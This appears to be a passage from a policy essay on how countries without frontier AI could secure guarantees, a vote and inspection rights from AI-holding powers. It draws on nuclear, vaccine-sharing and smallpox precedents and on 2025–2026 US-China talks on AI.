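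A country has less to bargain with after it has given something up. Ukraine transferred the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s, and in return the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine could not simply have kept a working arsenal, because Moscow had controlled the launch codes, but other governments still saw a nuclear power break its promise to a country that had disarmed.

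Contracts signed in advance are somewhat stronger. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, manufacturers that want such samples must first sign contracts promising something in return, such as a tenth of the vaccine they make during a pandemic. No influenza pandemic has yet tested those contracts. During the Covid pandemic, a different arrangement called COVAX was meant to supply two billion vaccine doses worldwide by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half, partly because India, home of its largest supplier, held back exports during its own outbreak.

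The same thing could happen with AI. A developer in California might sign a valid contract with a hospital in Kenya, and the American government could still forbid the developer to fulfill it. A guarantee is much more reliable if that government has signed it too.

A reserve outside the holder's control offers better protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a stock of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A country that has kept to its inspection agreement can buy from the reserve if its supply is interrupted for political reasons, so it doesn't have to find another supplier willing to sell during a crisis.

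An AI reserve might consist of a model's parameters stored on sealed computers in a neutral country. The computers would keep running the model if the developer cut off service. Storing a model would be more dangerous than storing reactor fuel, because a thief could copy the whole model. The model would also become outdated within months, so the developer would have to keep supplying new versions.

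Countries could also penalise the holder for breaking its word. The Economist raises the possibility that developers could promise a country the same models that Americans get, in return for data centres. A country that provided 2 percent of a company's computing power could do it little harm by switching off the electricity. If 15 such countries agreed to act together whenever one of them lost access, they could threaten to switch off 30 percent. They would have to convince the company that they would do it, since each would lose business too.

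Sharing profits is simpler than sharing models. Under a "windfall clause", which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, AI companies would bind themselves early to give away part of any extraordinary profits. For example, a company that promised 20 percent of all profit above 1 percent of world output (about $1.1 trillion) would owe $180 billion if it made $2 trillion in profit. Companies might agree now because such profits seem remote. But a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying it, and the payments would not give anyone influence over what it built.

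### Information, consultation, a vote and a veto

Governments often promise other countries a "voice" without specifying what power comes with it. The table separates four possibilities.

| Form of say | What an excluded country can do | Existing example | What the holder can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn about a danger or decision | The UN's scientific panel on AI | Withhold whatever no rule makes it disclose |
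| Consultation | State its view and expect a hearing | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Ignore the advice |
| A vote | Help to decide, but lose if outnumbered | The World Health Assembly on smallpox | Refuse to comply, since the Assembly cannot force it |
| A veto | Stop a decision alone | Any member's power to block the final document of a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Anything that does not need the document, such as building warheads |

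A vote can give excluded states more influence than a veto. Any party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can block a joint statement, but this power has made the statements bland without affecting the arsenals. No single country can dictate the outcome in the World Health Assembly, yet its members have together limited what two powerful governments do in their own laboratories.

The UN General Assembly created the AI panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 scientists summarise evidence about AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy, and governments discuss the findings at the Dialogue. Neither body deals with military AI or can demand access to a model. The panel could still help a country with few AI experts, which would otherwise have to rely on developers and the great powers for information.

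Access to meetings is also uneven. Natorski notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty, but none was African. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership in February 2026. In November, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

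The United States and China prefer to talk to each other. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that "super intelligence" in the American one is "AI" in the Chinese one. The dialogue is an exchange of views. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that for the channel, each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

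The next exchange was due in November, but on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it had not yet taken place and that neither side had said who would staff the channel. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation on its own. VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December.

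Even if the channel works well, it will not help third countries unless the two powers choose to include them. Australia would have had no right to an alert about the agent in its health insurance system. The international response to Chernobyl is a good precedent for doing better. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the disaster until Swedish workers detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring any country that has a nuclear accident to notify every country the fallout might reach. A similar rule for AI would not require any holder to share a model or give up its power to decide.

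Excluded states should have a vote on decisions with lasting effects, as well as being notified of them. Nearly 200 countries could vote every few years on the general terms, such as which experiments need outside approval. They would not each have a veto over every model, because that would amount to a ban. A group holding a third of the votes could be allowed to block a change, so that no single country, even a great power, could decide for everyone.

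### Terms that could win acceptance

The evidence is strongest for duties that apply to everyone and can be checked. Argentina and Brazil long refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they considered it discriminatory. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and both joined the treaty before the end of the decade. They had also returned to civilian rule and had little to fight about, so mutual inspection was not the only cause. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, requires holders to destroy their stocks under inspection. By 2023 the members had destroyed all declared stocks, although Syria hid part of its arsenal. But most armies could do without chemical weapons, and no holder has yet accepted equal duties for a technology it considered decisive.

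Holders can be inspected. Under their last arms treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year at nuclear bases, without revealing how their warheads worked. It is less certain that inspection makes excluded states more willing to accept a holder, because the main example is smallpox, which was an easier case for other reasons. The secret Soviet programme shows that inspectors need the right to visit places a holder has not declared. For AI, inspectors would need to check unreleased models and internal tests as well as the products on sale.

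Benefits seem most likely to win excluded states' acceptance if they arrive early or are outside the holder's control. Smallpox was eradicated before the argument over the remaining virus stocks began, while countries without nuclear weapons are still waiting for the disarmament promised in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The evidence on reserves is thin, since the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan has never had to supply a country during a long embargo.

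An expiry date is useful only if the arrangement ends unless the excluded states agree to renew it. The smallpox laboratories still hold their stocks more than a quarter of a century after the first deadline for destroying them, because the stocks stay in place whenever countries fail to agree. In 1995 the nuclear treaty's members gave up their chance to refuse renewal. Intelsat's smaller founders kept that chance and got better terms, but that is only one case, and it concerned satellites. With a dangerous technology, the end of an agreement must not free everyone from restraint at once. A safer rule would keep the ban on spreading the capability but suspend the holders' right to use it until enough of the other countries had agreed to new terms. The holders would then have a reason to offer something before the deadline.
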